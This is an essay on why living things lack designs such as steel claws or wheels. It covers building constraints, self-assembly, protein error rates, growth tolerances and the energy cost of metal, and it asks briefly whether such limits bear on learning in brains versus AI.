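# Growth, self-assembly and materials as limits on living design, and whether they limit learning

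## What does it mean to say that a design is closed to living things?

Organisms and machines face many of the same mechanical problems, such as supporting weight, cutting, pumping fluid and moving around, but they solve them with different materials and parts. Engineers use metals, furnaces, wheels, and components made in one factory and assembled in another. An organism has to build its body from its own cells, in water, near room temperature, while staying alive. Biologists who study the mechanics of animals and plants ask how many of the differences come from having to build this way and how many have other causes. The question also bears on artificial intelligence (AI), because brains grow while computers are manufactured, and some researchers hope to use comparisons between other machines and animals to predict how AI will compare with brains.

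In *Nature's Swell, But Is It Worth Copying?* (2003), the biologist Steven Vogel listed some of the devices that nature lacks. Animals and plants have no counterpart large enough to see of wheels on axles, pulleys, cams or capstans. As far as Vogel knew, no organism contains metallic material, although every cell has enzymes that handle metal atoms, and metal salts harden many body parts. Organisms glue fibres together or press them into layers, but they do not weave them. They also lack heat engines, which can be far more efficient than muscle and produce far more power for their weight.

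Natural materials can still match or outperform manufactured ones in some respects. By Vogel's figures, steel is twenty times as stiff as spider silk, but the two are equally strong in tension, and a kilogram of silk absorbs about a thousand times as much energy before breaking as a kilogram of steel. Overall, though, engineers have better materials. Stiffer biological materials tend to be less tough, and many manufactured materials combine stiffness and toughness far better.

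The absence of most forms from nature needs no explanation. *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?* (2021) points out that infinitely many forms have never been observed, so it makes sense to ask why one is missing only if there was some reason to expect it. Human technology gives us a reason to expect the devices on Vogel's list. They exist, so physics permits them, and humans, who are large land animals, find them useful.

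### Growth, and why selection needs small steps

Growth here means that a body's own living cells build it by dividing, enlarging and secreting material. Gilbert (2000), in *Developmental Constraints*, a section of the textbook *Developmental Biology*, lists six ways cells shape an animal: they divide, grow, change shape, migrate, die and secrete material around themselves. Physics limits each of these processes, and therefore what they can produce together. At a smaller scale, organisms also rely on self-assembly, in which parts join into an ordered structure through their own shapes and bonds. The protein shells of many viruses form this way.

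A building constraint limits a design because of how it must be made, rather than what it must do. A boat built in a cellar can be no wider than the cellar door, even if a wider boat would sail much better. Biologists more often speak of "developmental constraints", a looser idea. The standard definition, from 1985, includes any "bias on the production of variant phenotypes" (a phenotype is an organism's observable form and behaviour). *The logic of monsters* (2024) notes that calling something a bias requires knowing what unbiased variation would look like, which nobody does. Asking whether cells can make one particular object avoids that problem.

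Natural selection must also be able to reach the design. Selection works on differences that parents pass to their offspring. If the carriers of a variant leave more young than their neighbours, the variant becomes more common, and further changes can build on it. If a change helps only when combined with five others, selection won't favour it until those others are present, though it may still spread by luck if it does little harm.

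Selection also depends on which variants arise. The textbook section *Constraints on What Natural Selection Can Achieve* describes experiments in which the biologist Richard Lenski's team found that, under certain conditions, *E. coli* bacteria adapted at a rate proportional to the supply of new variants. That supply is always a tiny sample of what is possible. In *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, Solé, Kempes and colleagues (2024) point out that there are 20 to the power 1,000 possible proteins of 1,000 amino acids, far too many for all of them ever to arise. They add that this is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because a great many sequences do the same job and a new function may be only a few mutations away. A design is unreachable if cells could build it but evolution cannot get to it by small steps that are each useful.

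### Four explanations for a missing design

If a device that works well for engineers is missing from nature, there are four possible explanations:

- Cells cannot build it.
- Cells could build it, but evolution cannot reach it.
- It would be of no use where the organism lives.
- It would be of some use, but it costs more than it returns.

A design faces a building constraint only if cells cannot build it. More than one explanation for why living things lack a design can be true at once, and different evidence bears on each.

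Laboratory experiments can partly settle whether cells can build something, because an experimenter can provide the raw materials and the selection that nature did not. No known natural enzyme joins carbon to silicon. Frances Arnold's laboratory took a bacterial protein that normally carries electrons and repeatedly mutated and screened it until it made the bond. Three mutations were enough, according to *Machine learning-guided co-optimization of fitness and diversity facilitates combinatorial library design* (2024). *On the Potential of Silicon as a Building Block for Life* (2020) describes the conditions as contrived, because the chemists supplied a silicon compound that converts favourably to the product. Even so, the experiment showed that proteins can carry out the step. Carder, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Enantiodivergent Carbon–Phosphorus Bond Formation via Enzymatic Carbene Insertion*,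 have since used the same method to make enzymes that join carbon to phosphorus, which natural enzymes very rarely do.

One success of this kind disproves a building constraint, but failures are much weaker evidence for one, because the experimenters may have started from the wrong enzyme. The case for a building constraint therefore has to rest on a physical or chemical reason why the making cannot work. An online dispute about diamond bones was over whether such a reason exists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, had argued that diamond-making enzymes might be physically feasible and merely hard for evolution to find. The pseudonymous bhauth, in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, replied that diamond grows only through highly reactive intermediates, which enzymes cannot stabilise, whereas the ions of bone mineral dissolve in water and can be carried by proteins. One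 reader objected that enzymes often join carbon to carbon, for instance when they make fats. But each carbon atom in diamond has to bond to four others, and an atom that already has three fixed bonds cannot form the temporary double bond that many of the usual reactions need. The reader then agreed that the job would be very hard for enzymes. bhauth has the better argument because of the difficulty of forming that fourth bond. The absence of diamond bones in nature would not settle the question, since evolution might merely have failed to find the enzymes.

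To show that a design is unreachable, one looks for intermediate stages that do worse than the starting point. The human appendix may be an example. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) suggest that before surgery, people would have been better off without an appendix because it easily becomes infected. But a smaller appendix becomes infected more often. If so, selection cannot gradually shrink the organ until it disappears, even though a body could be built without it. Shared development can also make a design hard to reach. *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters* (2008) reports that when breeders select for the size of one eyespot in *Bicyclus* butterflies, all the eyespots change together, even those on other wing surfaces. The wing can make large or small spots, but changing one spot alone is harder.

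For usefulness, the best evidence comes from working out how the missing forms would perform. *Widespread convergence towards functional optimization in the lower jaws of crocodile-line archosaurs* (2024) did this for crocodiles and their extinct relatives. The study mapped possible jaw outlines, including ones that no known species has, and calculated how well each would work. Some outlines were impossible because the line crossed itself. Others were sound shapes that would have made bad jaws, and very few real species had anything like them. Those empty regions need no building constraint to explain them. (Ancestry left a mark on the jaws too, though a fairly weak one.)

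Traits that take a lot of energy appear in animals with energy to spare and are missing from the rest. In *Forbidden phenotypes and the limits of evolution*, Vermeij (2015) examined 32 such absences and attributed most of them to limited time and energy. For example, insects and vertebrates, which generally have fast metabolisms, have evolved societies many times, while shelled molluscs and sea urchins never have. Vermeij also warns against reading too much into any absence. Some 450 million years ago there were no flying animals, silk or leaves, and an observer at that time would have judged them all unattainable.

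Vermeij goes further and holds that natural selection is ultimately responsible even for the limits that others blame on development. His catalogue is a poor test of that claim for the devices engineers care about, because a list compiled his way would contain few building constraints. Almost all of the 32 gaps are confined to one branch of life or one habitat, so some other organism has the missing trait and cells can evidently produce it. He also mostly leaves out limits that come from structural materials. The only trait he finds missing from all of life is wheeled transport, and biologists still disagree about whether the obstacle is growing the wheels or the lack of roads.

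### A cat with steel claws

Steel claws illustrate the four explanations. A cat's claw forms when cells at its base fill with a tough protein, keratin, and die in place. To make a claw of steel, the cells would have to free iron from its compounds and lay it down as continuous metal, and the chemistry of iron in water at body temperature makes this difficult. Some bacteria make microscopic metal crystals, but Bostrom and Sandberg see no way for an organism to join these into solid metal. On present evidence, then, cells cannot build a steel claw.

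If living things could build with metal, evolution could perhaps have brought them part of the way to doing so. Some marine worms stiffen their fang-like jaws with metal salts, zinc in one family and copper in another, and Vogel reports that the salts become more concentrated towards the tip. Each small addition could plausibly have made the jaw slightly better. But nobody has described useful steps that lead from metal salts to metal itself.

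Vogel's article hints that stronger tips would help. A computer model that shapes a tiger's claw so that the stress is the same everywhere produces a claw far too blunt, so a real claw must bear more stress near its point. A reviewer of Vogel's earlier book *Cats' Paws and Catapults*, writing in American Scientist (1998), doubted that animals would gain from metal at all. Metal is tough because it bends before it breaks, but an animal cannot hammer a bent tooth straight. Teeth that keep growing, as a horse's do, or that fall out and regrow, as a shark's do, are probably better. That seems right for teeth and claws, which wear out anyway, but less obviously right for a bone that has to last a lifetime. A cat with iron in its claws would also lose some of it each time it shed a claw's outer sheath, and it needs iron for its blood.

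Cats' inability to build steel is enough to explain why they have no steel claws. To know whether cats are worse off without them, we would also have to know how useful steel claws would be and what drawbacks they would have. A proven limit on what an animal can build may put it at a great disadvantage or almost none.

### The evolutionary heuristic

Bostrom and Sandberg devised a rule of thumb for such cases in their work on human enhancement, the use of drugs or other interventions to improve a healthy body or mind. Their "evolutionary heuristic" is to ask why we have not already evolved to have the proposed improvement. If nobody can give a good answer, the improvement probably has a hidden drawback.

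They accept three kinds of answer. The first is that conditions may have changed. The brain is 2 per cent of the body's mass and uses about 20 per cent of its energy, so extra brain tissue may have used more energy than its benefits justified when food was scarce, but might be worthwhile now. The second is that people may want something that selection never rewarded, such as contraception. The third is that evolution may have been unable to produce the trait. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) later called this "evolutionary incapacity".

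Incapacity covers both building constraints and unreachable designs, and the authors separate them. Their "fundamental inability" is close to a building constraint, and their examples are diamond tooth enamel, a titanium skeleton and high-performance silicon chips. By their figure, adding a pair of carbon atoms to diamond's surface takes about twenty times the energy that cells get from splitting one molecule of ATP, their usual fuel. The appendix, by contrast, is stuck in a "local optimum", where every small change makes things worse. An engineer can escape a local optimum by starting with the goal and making all the necessary changes together.

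Evolution may also simply not have had time. If a variant gives its carriers a 0.1 per cent advantage and starts as one gene copy in 10,000, the ratio of new copies to old grows by a factor of 1.001 each generation, and it takes about 9,200 generations to reach one half. (Bostrom and colleagues give this figure for a recessive variant, which helps only individuals with two copies. The arithmetic fits a variant that helps with a single copy. A recessive one would need something like ten million generations, because at the start almost nobody has two.)

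Under the heuristic, we can say that evolution could not produce a trait only if cells had no way to achieve the same result, whether by the engineer's means or any other. If they had another way, the question of why they did not take it remains open. No animal can grow a steel claw, for example, but a claw that regrows also stays sharp.

### Hardware and learning rule

The same condition applies to brains. Cells cannot make a silicon chip, but they may still be able to do what the chip does. The hardware, meaning the neurons and wiring or the chips that physically compute, is separate from the learning rule. Brains and artificial neural networks both store much of what they learn in weights, the adjustable strengths of their connections, and a learning rule is the procedure that changes the weights in response to experience. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational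 Zones* (2023), which is about where computation could occur in the universe, similarly separates limits that come from the physical substrate, such as energy use, from limits that come from software or mathematics.

Arguments from engineering to AI can easily cross that line unnoticed. The research group AI Impacts, in *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions*, proposed to measure how quickly engineers had caught up with evolution on some thirty problems and to draw lessons for AI. The candidates include flying, tensile strength, pumping blood and storing energy, and none is a problem of learning. The group had no results when it described the project. It is also unclear how much of a brain's design reflects any limit. *Network morphospace* (2015) notes that brains share features with many other networks, but leaves open whether this is because nothing else would work or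 because the networks we know are a small sample of the possible ones.

The distinction matters because better materials do not necessarily improve learning. Suppose an engineer moves an artificial network to chips that run ten times as fast and leaves the learning rule alone. The network now learns in a tenth of the time, but it needs just as many examples as before and, apart from rounding errors, ends up with the same weights. To get more ability out of the same examples, the engineer would have to change the rule. Materials could still limit learning indirectly, if a good learning rule needed signals or connections that growing tissue cannot provide. To establish this for a particular rule, someone would have to show that tissue cannot provide what the rule needs and that neurons have no other way to get the same effect.

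## How do cells build a body, and what does that rule out?

Tendon, the tissue that connects muscle to bone, shows the whole sequence from gene to self-assembly to tissue, because most of its solid matter is one protein, collagen.

A cell first copies a collagen gene from DNA into messenger RNA, which leaves the nucleus. Ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machines, move along the messenger RNA and join amino acids into a chain, adding one for every three letters of the RNA. *In Vitro Bone Cell Models* explains that every third amino acid has to be glycine, or the chain will not fold properly. Three chains wind round each other into a rod 300 nanometres long (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Extra pieces at both ends stop the rod from joining other rods while it is inside the cell.

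Outside the cell, enzymes cut off the end pieces. According to *Inhibition of collagen fibril formation*, this uncovers short stretches that bind to particular sites on neighbouring rods. The rods then line up in a staggered pattern to form a fibril, a thin thread whose pattern repeats every 67 nanometres.

Collagen can assemble into fibrils in a test tube with no cells present. In the body, however, Kadler, Hill and Canty-Laird (2008) report in *Collagen fibrillogenesis* that fibrils of the main collagen form only when several other proteins are present, including some on cell surfaces. Researchers disagree about how far cells also arrange the fibrils. In the tail tendon of an embryonic mouse, neat parallel bundles of fibrils appear between cells within a day. *Modeling collagen fibril self-assembly from extracellular medium in embryonic tendon* argues that this is too fast for existing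 accounts in which cells direct the arrangement, and proposes that the fibrils pack themselves. The two views overlap, because cells could control when and where collagen assembles by releasing the rod-shaped molecules and cutting their ends, while the molecules pack without further direction.

The National Research Council's *Materials Research to Meet 21st-Century Defense Needs* (2003) uses the collagen in tendon to illustrate how a sequence of simple joining steps can produce a complicated material. Each step depends only on the shapes and bonds of the pieces from the step before, so nothing in the tendon has to represent the finished structure.

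### Why the bonds have to be weak

Molecules in water constantly jostle one another, which breaks weak bonds. Physicists measure bond strength at this scale in units of kT, roughly the energy of one molecule's random motion. Other things being equal, each extra kT makes a bond last about 2.7 times longer. Suppose the right part binds at ten points, worth 1 kT each, and a wrong part matches at only five of them. The right part is bound by 5 kT more, so it stays about 150 times longer (2.7⁵). The wrong part usually drops off before anything else can attach to it, and another part takes its place.

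In *Molecular-level observation of the self-assembly of a virus-like particle*, Asor, Loewenthal and colleagues (2026) watched an engineered hollow shell assemble itself. The shell, which is being evaluated as a carrier for vaccines, has 60 identical proteins that form 20 triplets, and the triplets join into a twelve-sided ball. The team attached triplets to an artificial membrane to keep them in view and weighed individual clusters by the light they scattered. Two triplets that met stayed together for an average of 0.65 seconds. Five triplets could close into a ring, where each has two neighbours, and these rings were much more common than they would be if clusters simply became rarer with size. A ring was more likely to grow than to fall apart. Assembly then paused at larger closed shapes on the way to the full shell.

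Because single contacts are so weak, the share of protein that ends up in complete shells depends heavily on the protein's concentration. Complete shells held 15 per cent of the protein at a concentration of 58 nanomolar and 82 per cent at six times that concentration. Half-built shells were very rare in the dilute solution, even though thousands of partial structures are possible.

Self-assembly fails when parts form a wrong structure that is too stable to come apart, which chemists call a kinetic trap. If parts stuck permanently wherever they first touched, they would form a disordered clump. *Geometric Defects and Icosahedral Viruses* (Wang, Mukhopadhyay and Zlotnick, 2018) describes this problem in virus shells, where weak contacts allow defects to "melt out" but strong ones lock them in. Having too many parts at once can also cause a trap. *On the Effect of Thermodynamic Equilibrium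 on the Assembly Efficiency* recounts an experiment in which a highly concentrated rotavirus protein formed sheets and helices. Diluting the mixture turned them back into spheres, so these traps were reversible.

All this seems to imply that anything self-assembled must be flimsy, and tendons are not flimsy. Organisms get round the problem by assembling first and hardening afterwards. Wang and colleagues give the example of two viruses that infect bacteria, P22 and HK97, which first form a fragile shell and later convert it into an extremely stable one. Collagen fibrils likewise gain strong chemical cross-links after the rods have found their places. (Defects are not always a fault, either. At least 40 per cent of Ross River virus particles show disorder in their inner shells, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this helps the shell fall apart once it is inside a cell.)

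### How many different parts can sort themselves out?

A car has thousands of different parts, and a worker or robot puts each one in its place. Self-assembling parts reach their places by fit alone, and the more kinds there are, the more often two kinds will resemble each other.

Huntley, Murugan and Brenner (2016), in *The Information Capacity of Specific Interactions*, calculated how quickly this becomes a problem. In one of their models, each "lock" is a row of ten sites, each of one of four chemical types, and its "key" has the same row. This allows 1,048,576 different rows. But when the researchers drew pairs at random, the system's ability to match keys to locks peaked at about 146 pairs and fell as more were added. Even at the peak, wrong pairings were so common that the system performed like one with only 44 perfectly distinct pairs.

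Longer rows would help if they could bind more strongly, but a bond much stronger than 10 kT is effectively irreversible, so mistakes become permanent. More chemical types would also help, but even with an unlimited number of them, the 10 kT ceiling limits the system to the equivalent of roughly 780 distinct pairs. Shape gives more capacity than chemistry for the same number of sites, because two mismatched surfaces usually touch at only one point. Proteins use both, and Huntley and colleagues found that coating shaped surfaces with chemical types can give more capacity than the sum of the two used separately.

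These figures come from particular models and are not a universal limit. In a real structure, several neighbours hold each part, so no single bond has to select the right part alone. *Hierarchical assembly may be a way to make large information-rich structures* (2015) puts the number of distinct parts that can assemble with reversible bonds at about 1,000, and *The Art of Designing DNA Nanostructures with CAD Software* describes objects that laboratories have built from hundreds or thousands of different short DNA strands. Building in stages may raise the number further. In the 2015 paper's simulations, small pieces formed first and then joined into bigger ones, and this worked even with very strong bonds, as long as only the right parts could form them. The simulations stopped after five stages because larger simulations took too long to run.

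Building several structures from one set of parts would save a cell effort, but it also makes assembly harder. *Resolving Speed and Encoding Bottlenecks in Fast Heteromeric Self-Assembly* (2025) shows that if a part has different neighbours in two structures, both neighbours bind equally well and the growing structure can become a mixture. The set can reliably build more than one structure only if every critical step needs several bonds at once.

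Cells reduce these problems by keeping parts separate until they are needed, as they do with collagen. Still, no animal self-assembles from a mixture of its proteins. Self-assembly makes fibrils, membranes and molecular machines, but anything much larger depends on where living cells divide, move and deposit material.

### Wrong amino acids

The National Research Council says organisms have "virtually error-free control" over where each atom in a molecule goes. That is nearly true for a single protein, but small errors add up in a machine made of many proteins. *Evidence that non-cognate proteinogenic amino acids generate immunogenic neoepitopes* repeats a commonly quoted error rate of one wrong amino acid in 10,000. At that rate, a protein of 400 amino acids has a 96 per cent chance of being flawless (0.9999 to the power 400). A machine of 50 such proteins contains 20,000 amino acids, so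 its chance of being flawless is only 13.5 per cent.

The true rate is probably higher. *Error-prone translation as a driver of proteostasis collapse and neurodegeneration* cites reported rates from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. Many older measurements tested one three-letter word of the genetic code in one protein. Stikeleather, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Translation accuracy in E. coli*, instead cut up the proteins of whole bacteria, weighed the fragments and looked for weights that one swapped amino acid would explain. They found about 2 errors per 1,000. Chemical damage can look like an error, so the team excluded seven kinds of swap, but some false positives may remain. The team also collected the bacteria after they had stopped growing, and stress can raise the error rate. But Landerer, Poehls and Toth-Petroczy (2024), in *Fitness Effects of Phenotypic Mutations at Proteome-Scale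 Reveal Optimality of Translation Machinery*, combined well over a hundred data sets from *E. coli* and yeast, and estimated that 20 to 23 per cent of proteins contain at least one wrong amino acid. For a protein of typical length, that implies a rate a little under 1 in 1,000.

| Error rate | Flawless proteins (400 amino acids) | Average errors in a 50-protein machine | Flawless machines |
|---|---|---|---|
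| 1 in 10,000 | 96% | 2 | 13.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 67% | 20 | 2 in a billion |
| 2 in 1,000 | 45% | 40 | effectively none |

At the error rates that recent work supports, cells almost never build a large protein machine without mistakes. They survive because most errors do little harm. Landerer and colleagues estimate that 74 per cent of errors in *E. coli* and 94 per cent in yeast are neutral, meaning their effect on reproduction is too small for natural selection to act on. An *E. coli* machine with 40 errors would still have about ten that are not neutral, so most of those must be mild as well. Cells therefore cannot reliably build a large protein machine that fails if any one of its amino acids is wrong.

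### Proofreading and quality control

Without proofreading, ribosomes would make far more errors. Small carrier molecules, transfer RNAs, bring amino acids to the ribosome, and a carrier with the wrong amino acid may fit almost as well as the right one. Koslover, Lin and Phillips (2025), in *Many will enter, few will win*, estimate that these near-fits outnumber the right carrier by about four to one and bind only a few kT more weakly. If the gap is 4 kT (chosen here for illustration), the near-fits will together occupy the site about 7 per cent as often as the right carrier. They put the error rate from binding alone at above 5 per cent. At 5 per cent, only about one in a billion proteins of 400 amino acids would be free of errors.

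The ribosome improves on this by testing each carrier twice. After the carrier binds, a helper protein splits a molecule of GTP, a fuel similar to ATP. That step is practically irreversible, and after it the carrier has another chance to fall off before its amino acid joins the chain. If the wrong carrier is again at a 4 kT disadvantage, the second test cuts errors by another factor of about 55, to 0.13 per cent. Without this fuel, the carriers could reach and leave the second stage by the same route, and two tests would do no better than one. John Hopfield and Jacques Ninio proposed this mechanism, kinetic proofreading, in the 1970s. The enzymes that load amino acids onto their carriers also have editing steps, which *The tRNA identity landscape for aminoacylation and beyond* reviews.

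Extra testing takes more fuel and time because it also rejects some of the right carriers. Koslover and colleagues report that measured reaction rates suggest the ribosome works near its top speed, with an error rate about ten times higher than it could otherwise achieve. So the error rate is due partly to the fuel and time that greater accuracy would take, and not entirely to a building constraint.

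Cells also destroy parts that aren't built into a larger structure. Yagita, Zavodszky and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of orphan subunit recognition during assembly quality control*, studied a barrel of two eight-protein rings that helps other proteins fold. Human cells destroyed about 20 per cent of one of the eight proteins within four hours of making it. Removing an enzyme called HERC2 stopped nearly all of this destruction. HERC2 marks loose copies for disposal using an adaptor protein that binds to them but not to the finished barrel. In animals, leftover parts like these make up most of what quality control removes, according to *Convergence of orphan quality control pathways at a ubiquitin chain-elongating ligase*.

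Finding faults early saves protein. At one error per 10,000 amino acids, a cell that could discard every flawed protein before assembly would make about 52 proteins for each perfect 50-part machine. If it could test only finished machines and had to discard faulty ones whole, it would need about 370. But cells have no test that catches every wrong amino acid. They detect proteins that misfold or stay unattached, so they miss a protein with a harmless substitution.

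### What growth requires

Above the scale of molecules, growth has to follow several rules, and each excludes something that engineers use.

Nearly all building material has to reach its place dissolved in water or attached to something that water can carry. Organisms therefore can't pour a large part in one go, as a glassworks does when it floats molten glass on molten tin to make a window. They can still make large pieces of glass, but more slowly. Deep-sea sponges take dissolved silica from seawater and deposit it in thin layers, and one species makes a glass rod up to three metres long.

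The material also has to come from food and the immediate surroundings. The catalytic converter in a car's exhaust contains a few grams of platinum and related metals. Platinum makes up a few parts per billion of the Earth's crust, so an animal would have to process hundreds of tonnes of ordinary rock to collect one gram. Mining companies look for rare, rich deposits and ship the metal across the world. Animals travel for minerals too, as elephants do to salt licks, but only for minerals they can find in useful amounts.

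Animals add new material at surfaces where there are living cells. A snail cannot stretch its existing shell, so it enlarges the opening by adding to the lip, and the shell keeps roughly the same shape because it grows as a widening spiral. A rigid, seamless hollow ball cannot grow along with the animal inside it. Sea urchin shells come close, but they consist of many plates with living tissue at the joins, and each plate grows at its edges.

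A growing part has to stay connected to its supply of material. A wheel that turned freely on an axle would twist and tear any blood vessel that ran into it, so material would have to cross the gap some other way. Bacteria, for example, build their rotating flagella by passing new parts up a channel inside the filament. For the same reason, an animal can't grow a spare part elsewhere and fit it later.

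Finally, the body has to work at every size on the way to adulthood. A bridge that stands up only when complete can rest on scaffolding until then, but a young animal usually has to feed and move with whatever it has grown so far. If an animal doubles in every dimension, it weighs eight times as much, but its leg bones are only four times as large in cross-section and bear twice the stress. Its proportions therefore have to change as it grows, or it has to carry more bone than it needs when young. Eggs, wombs and parents relax this rule by feeding and protecting young that could not manage alone. A design could meet this rule and still fail the separate requirement that evolution proceed by small useful steps, which applies to a series of adult designs over many generations.

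### Ways round the rules

Insects, crabs and their relatives have a rigid outer skeleton, which they replace by moulting as they grow. The animal secretes a new, soft skeleton under the old one, splits the old one and climbs out. It then swells with water or air before the new skeleton hardens, which leaves it room to grow. Moulting allows a growing animal to be fully enclosed in a hard skeleton, but leaves it soft and nearly defenceless for a while each time it moults. Moulting may also limit how large such animals can get on land, where a soft body would sag under its own weight.

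Metamorphosis removes much of the need for a body to work at every size. The caterpillar does the eating and growing. Inside the pupa, much of its body breaks down, and the adult develops largely from groups of cells that the larva kept in reserve. A butterfly does not grow after it emerges, so its wings have to work at only one size. But the pupa has to stay alive during the rebuilding, living on food the caterpillar stored and usually unable to move away from danger.

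Many body parts work after the cells that made them have died or withdrawn. A growing feather has a blood supply in its shaft, which retreats when the feather is complete, so the bird flies with feathers made of dead protein. Water rises through a tree in pipes made of the walls of dead cells. These parts can be thinner, drier or harder than living tissue, but the body cannot repair them from within when they wear.

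The rules of growth constrain animals less when they build outside their bodies. A spider stores silk as dissolved protein, which turns solid as the spider draws it out. The spider then puts each thread in place, which growth could never do with separate parts. Caddisfly larvae collect sand grains and make tubes out of them. Vogel's observation that organisms do not weave holds for tissues, but weaverbirds use their beaks to knot and weave strips of grass into nests. The materials still come from nearby, but they need not be dissolved or supplied with blood, and the animal's survival does not have to depend on a half-finished nest. Human factories take this further, so the rules of growth limit the materials in animals' bodies far more than the things animals can make.

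### How accurate is growth?

At the scale of molecules, growth is more accurate than machining. Fine grinding in a machine shop holds a metal part to within about 1,000 nanometres, more than three times the length of a 300-nanometre collagen rod. Chip factories can align one layer of a chip with the next to within a few nanometres, but cells place individual atoms within a molecule. They can do this because the parts are identical to begin with. One carbon atom is the same size as another, and an amino acid is either the right one or a wrong one. The remaining errors are wrong or missing parts. Asor and colleagues found that their shells weighed slightly less on average than expected at the higher concentration, possibly because some lacked one of their 20 triplets.

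At the scale of organs, the comparison reverses. A person's two legs are a fair test because they share the same genes and food. In X-ray measurements, an adult's legs differ in length by about 5 millimetres on average, and each leg is roughly 900 millimetres long. For a metal part of that length, the "medium" grade of ISO 2768, the international standard for general tolerances, allows an error of 0.8 millimetres either way. A workshop that needs a close fit can keep the error within about a tenth of a millimetre.

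Still, a difference of 5 millimetres is impressively small for growth by repeated cell division. If one of two equal groups of cells divides 1 per cent faster than the other, after about 20 doublings it will have about 15 per cent more cells, which makes the organ about 5 per cent longer if its shape stays the same. In a leg, that would be more than 40 millimetres. Real limbs do not grow quite so simply, but the gap between 40 millimetres and 5 suggests that the body corrects differences as it grows and does not rely on getting each rate right in advance.

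The focus of the image guides the eye's growth. A human eye is about 24 millimetres long, and an error in length of about a third of a millimetre blurs the image enough to call for glasses. Chicks that wear lenses grow longer or shorter eyes, depending on the lens, and so come to see sharply through it. Joints also depend on use for their shape. When researchers paralyse chick embryos, the joints develop abnormally and may fuse.

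Growth can therefore produce a close fit between two parts that develop together, such as a kneecap and the rest of the knee, even if neither has a precise size. It cannot make organs to a standard size, the way a factory makes pistons that fit any engine of the same model. Collagen rods, by contrast, are as interchangeable as factory parts, so any rod can take any place in the fibril.

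## Why does no organism build with metal or furnace heat?

Steel, aluminium, brick, window glass and silicon chips all pass through a furnace at some stage. Organisms grow without furnace heat, and nobody has found one with a structural part made of metal. These two absences have partly different causes, since some metals form in water at room temperature and some organisms make glass at low temperatures.

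### What metal would give an animal

A bone or shell has to be stiff, so that it bends little under load, and tough, so that it does not crack. Vogel used a plot of stiffness against the energy needed to make a crack to show that living materials tend to gain one property at the expense of the other. Living materials range from jellyfish jelly to coral and tooth enamel, and they vary in stiffness about as widely as the materials engineers have, but even the materials of ancient technology combine stiffness and toughness better.

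Later measurements fit this pattern. Schofield, Bailey and colleagues (2021), in *The homogenous alternative to biomineralization*, tested claws and teeth from several animals with the same instruments, and the first, third and fourth rows below come from their paper. The figures for bone and steel come mainly from *Why are your bones not made of steel?*, a 2010 Materials Today article by the bone researcher David Taylor. Taylor gives fracture toughness, which can be converted to energy by squaring it and dividing by stiffness. For bone that is (4 MPa√m)² ÷ 15 GPa, or about 1,100 joules per square metre of crack.

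| Material | Stiffness (GPa) | Energy to make a crack (J/m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat claw | 5 | 13,300 |
| Bone | 15 | 1,100 |
| Crab claw, hardened with calcium mineral | 35 | 350 |
| Chiton tooth, hardened with iron mineral | 50 | 200 |
| Alloy steel | 200 | 8,000 |

A chiton is a mollusc that scrapes algae off rocks. The steel is more than five times as stiff as the crab's claw and takes over twenty times as much energy to crack. A cat's claw is even harder to crack, though the results of the nine tests on it varied widely. It is only about as stiff as a hard plastic.

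Metals also conduct electricity. Copper does so tens of millions of times better than salty body fluid, yet nerves contain no metal wiring. Many metals stay strong at several hundred degrees, which is useful in an engine but not in an animal.

Spider silk, often cited as the natural material that beats steel, absorbs about a hundred times as much energy per kilogram as hard steel wire before breaking, and perhaps ten times as much as a softer steel that stretches a long way. The thousandfold advantage derived from Vogel's table rests on a figure for steel that is too low. At the strength and stiffness he gives, 2 GPa and 200 GPa, steel must stretch by at least 1 per cent before it breaks, which means absorbing at least ½ × 2 GPa × 0.01, or 10 megajoules per cubic metre. The table gives 1. Its extensibilities do not fit its energy figures either. It lists silk's as 10, which would mean stretching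 to eleven times its length and absorbing thousands of megajoules per cubic metre, but the table gives 200. Dragline silk actually stretches by something like 30 per cent.

That is still a large advantage, but silk gives back only 35 per cent of the energy it absorbs. This suits a web, because an insect that flies into it does not bounce out. Silk is too stretchy to make a useful skeleton.

### Weight and wear

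Steel is about four times as dense as bone, so a solid steel skeleton would be very heavy, but a thin-walled steel tube can weigh the same as a bone. For a thigh bone 28 millimetres across with a 14-millimetre marrow cavity, a steel tube of the same width and weight would have a wall 1.4 millimetres thick. Bending would stress the tube about 2.7 times as much as the bone, but Taylor reports that alloy steels can be ten times as strong, so the tube would still be nearly four times further from breaking. For titanium alloy, Taylor reports 1.3 times the stress in bone, while the dimensions used here give 1.7 times. The alloy is five times as strong as bone, so on either figure a titanium tube would also be much further from breaking.

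Unlike metal, living bone repairs itself. In a follow-up article, *What we can't learn from nature* (2011), Taylor notes that bones and plant stems carry higher stresses than an engineer would allow in the same material, partly because their cells continually detect and repair damage. But metal would need less repair, since titanium alloy can withstand repeated stresses of about 500 MPa, more than five times what it would experience as a bone.

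Eliezer Yudkowsky has given a different reason why stronger bone might be of little use. In a reply to the forum post *Why Yudkowsky Is Wrong About Covalently Bonded Equivalents*, he argues that a body hit hard enough fails at its weakest point, so there is little selection for stronger bone if muscle tears first. This is a fair point about a rhinoceros horn, but it is less convincing about falls. Skeletons of wild gibbons often have healed fractures, so bone evidently does break in animals that survive. A metal skeleton would probably be useful to at least some animals.

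### The energy to make iron

Another forum post, *Why Is Flesh So Weak?*, briefly argues that claws aren't made of steel because there isn't much iron around and turning it into claws takes too much energy, but the second reason is wrong.

Iron in nature is mostly bound to oxygen. Separating them takes at least 371 kilojoules per mole of iron, which is 56 grams. Splitting a mole of ATP inside a cell releases about 50 kilojoules, so each iron atom costs at least 7.4 ATPs and each gram of iron costs 0.13 moles of ATP. For comparison, linking ready-made amino acids into protein takes about four ATPs each. At an average of 110 grams per mole, that comes to 0.036 moles of ATP per gram of protein. Iron therefore costs between three and four times as much as protein by weight, and about twenty times as much by volume. (An organism that has to make its own amino acids generally spends more on a gram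 of protein than on a gram of iron.)

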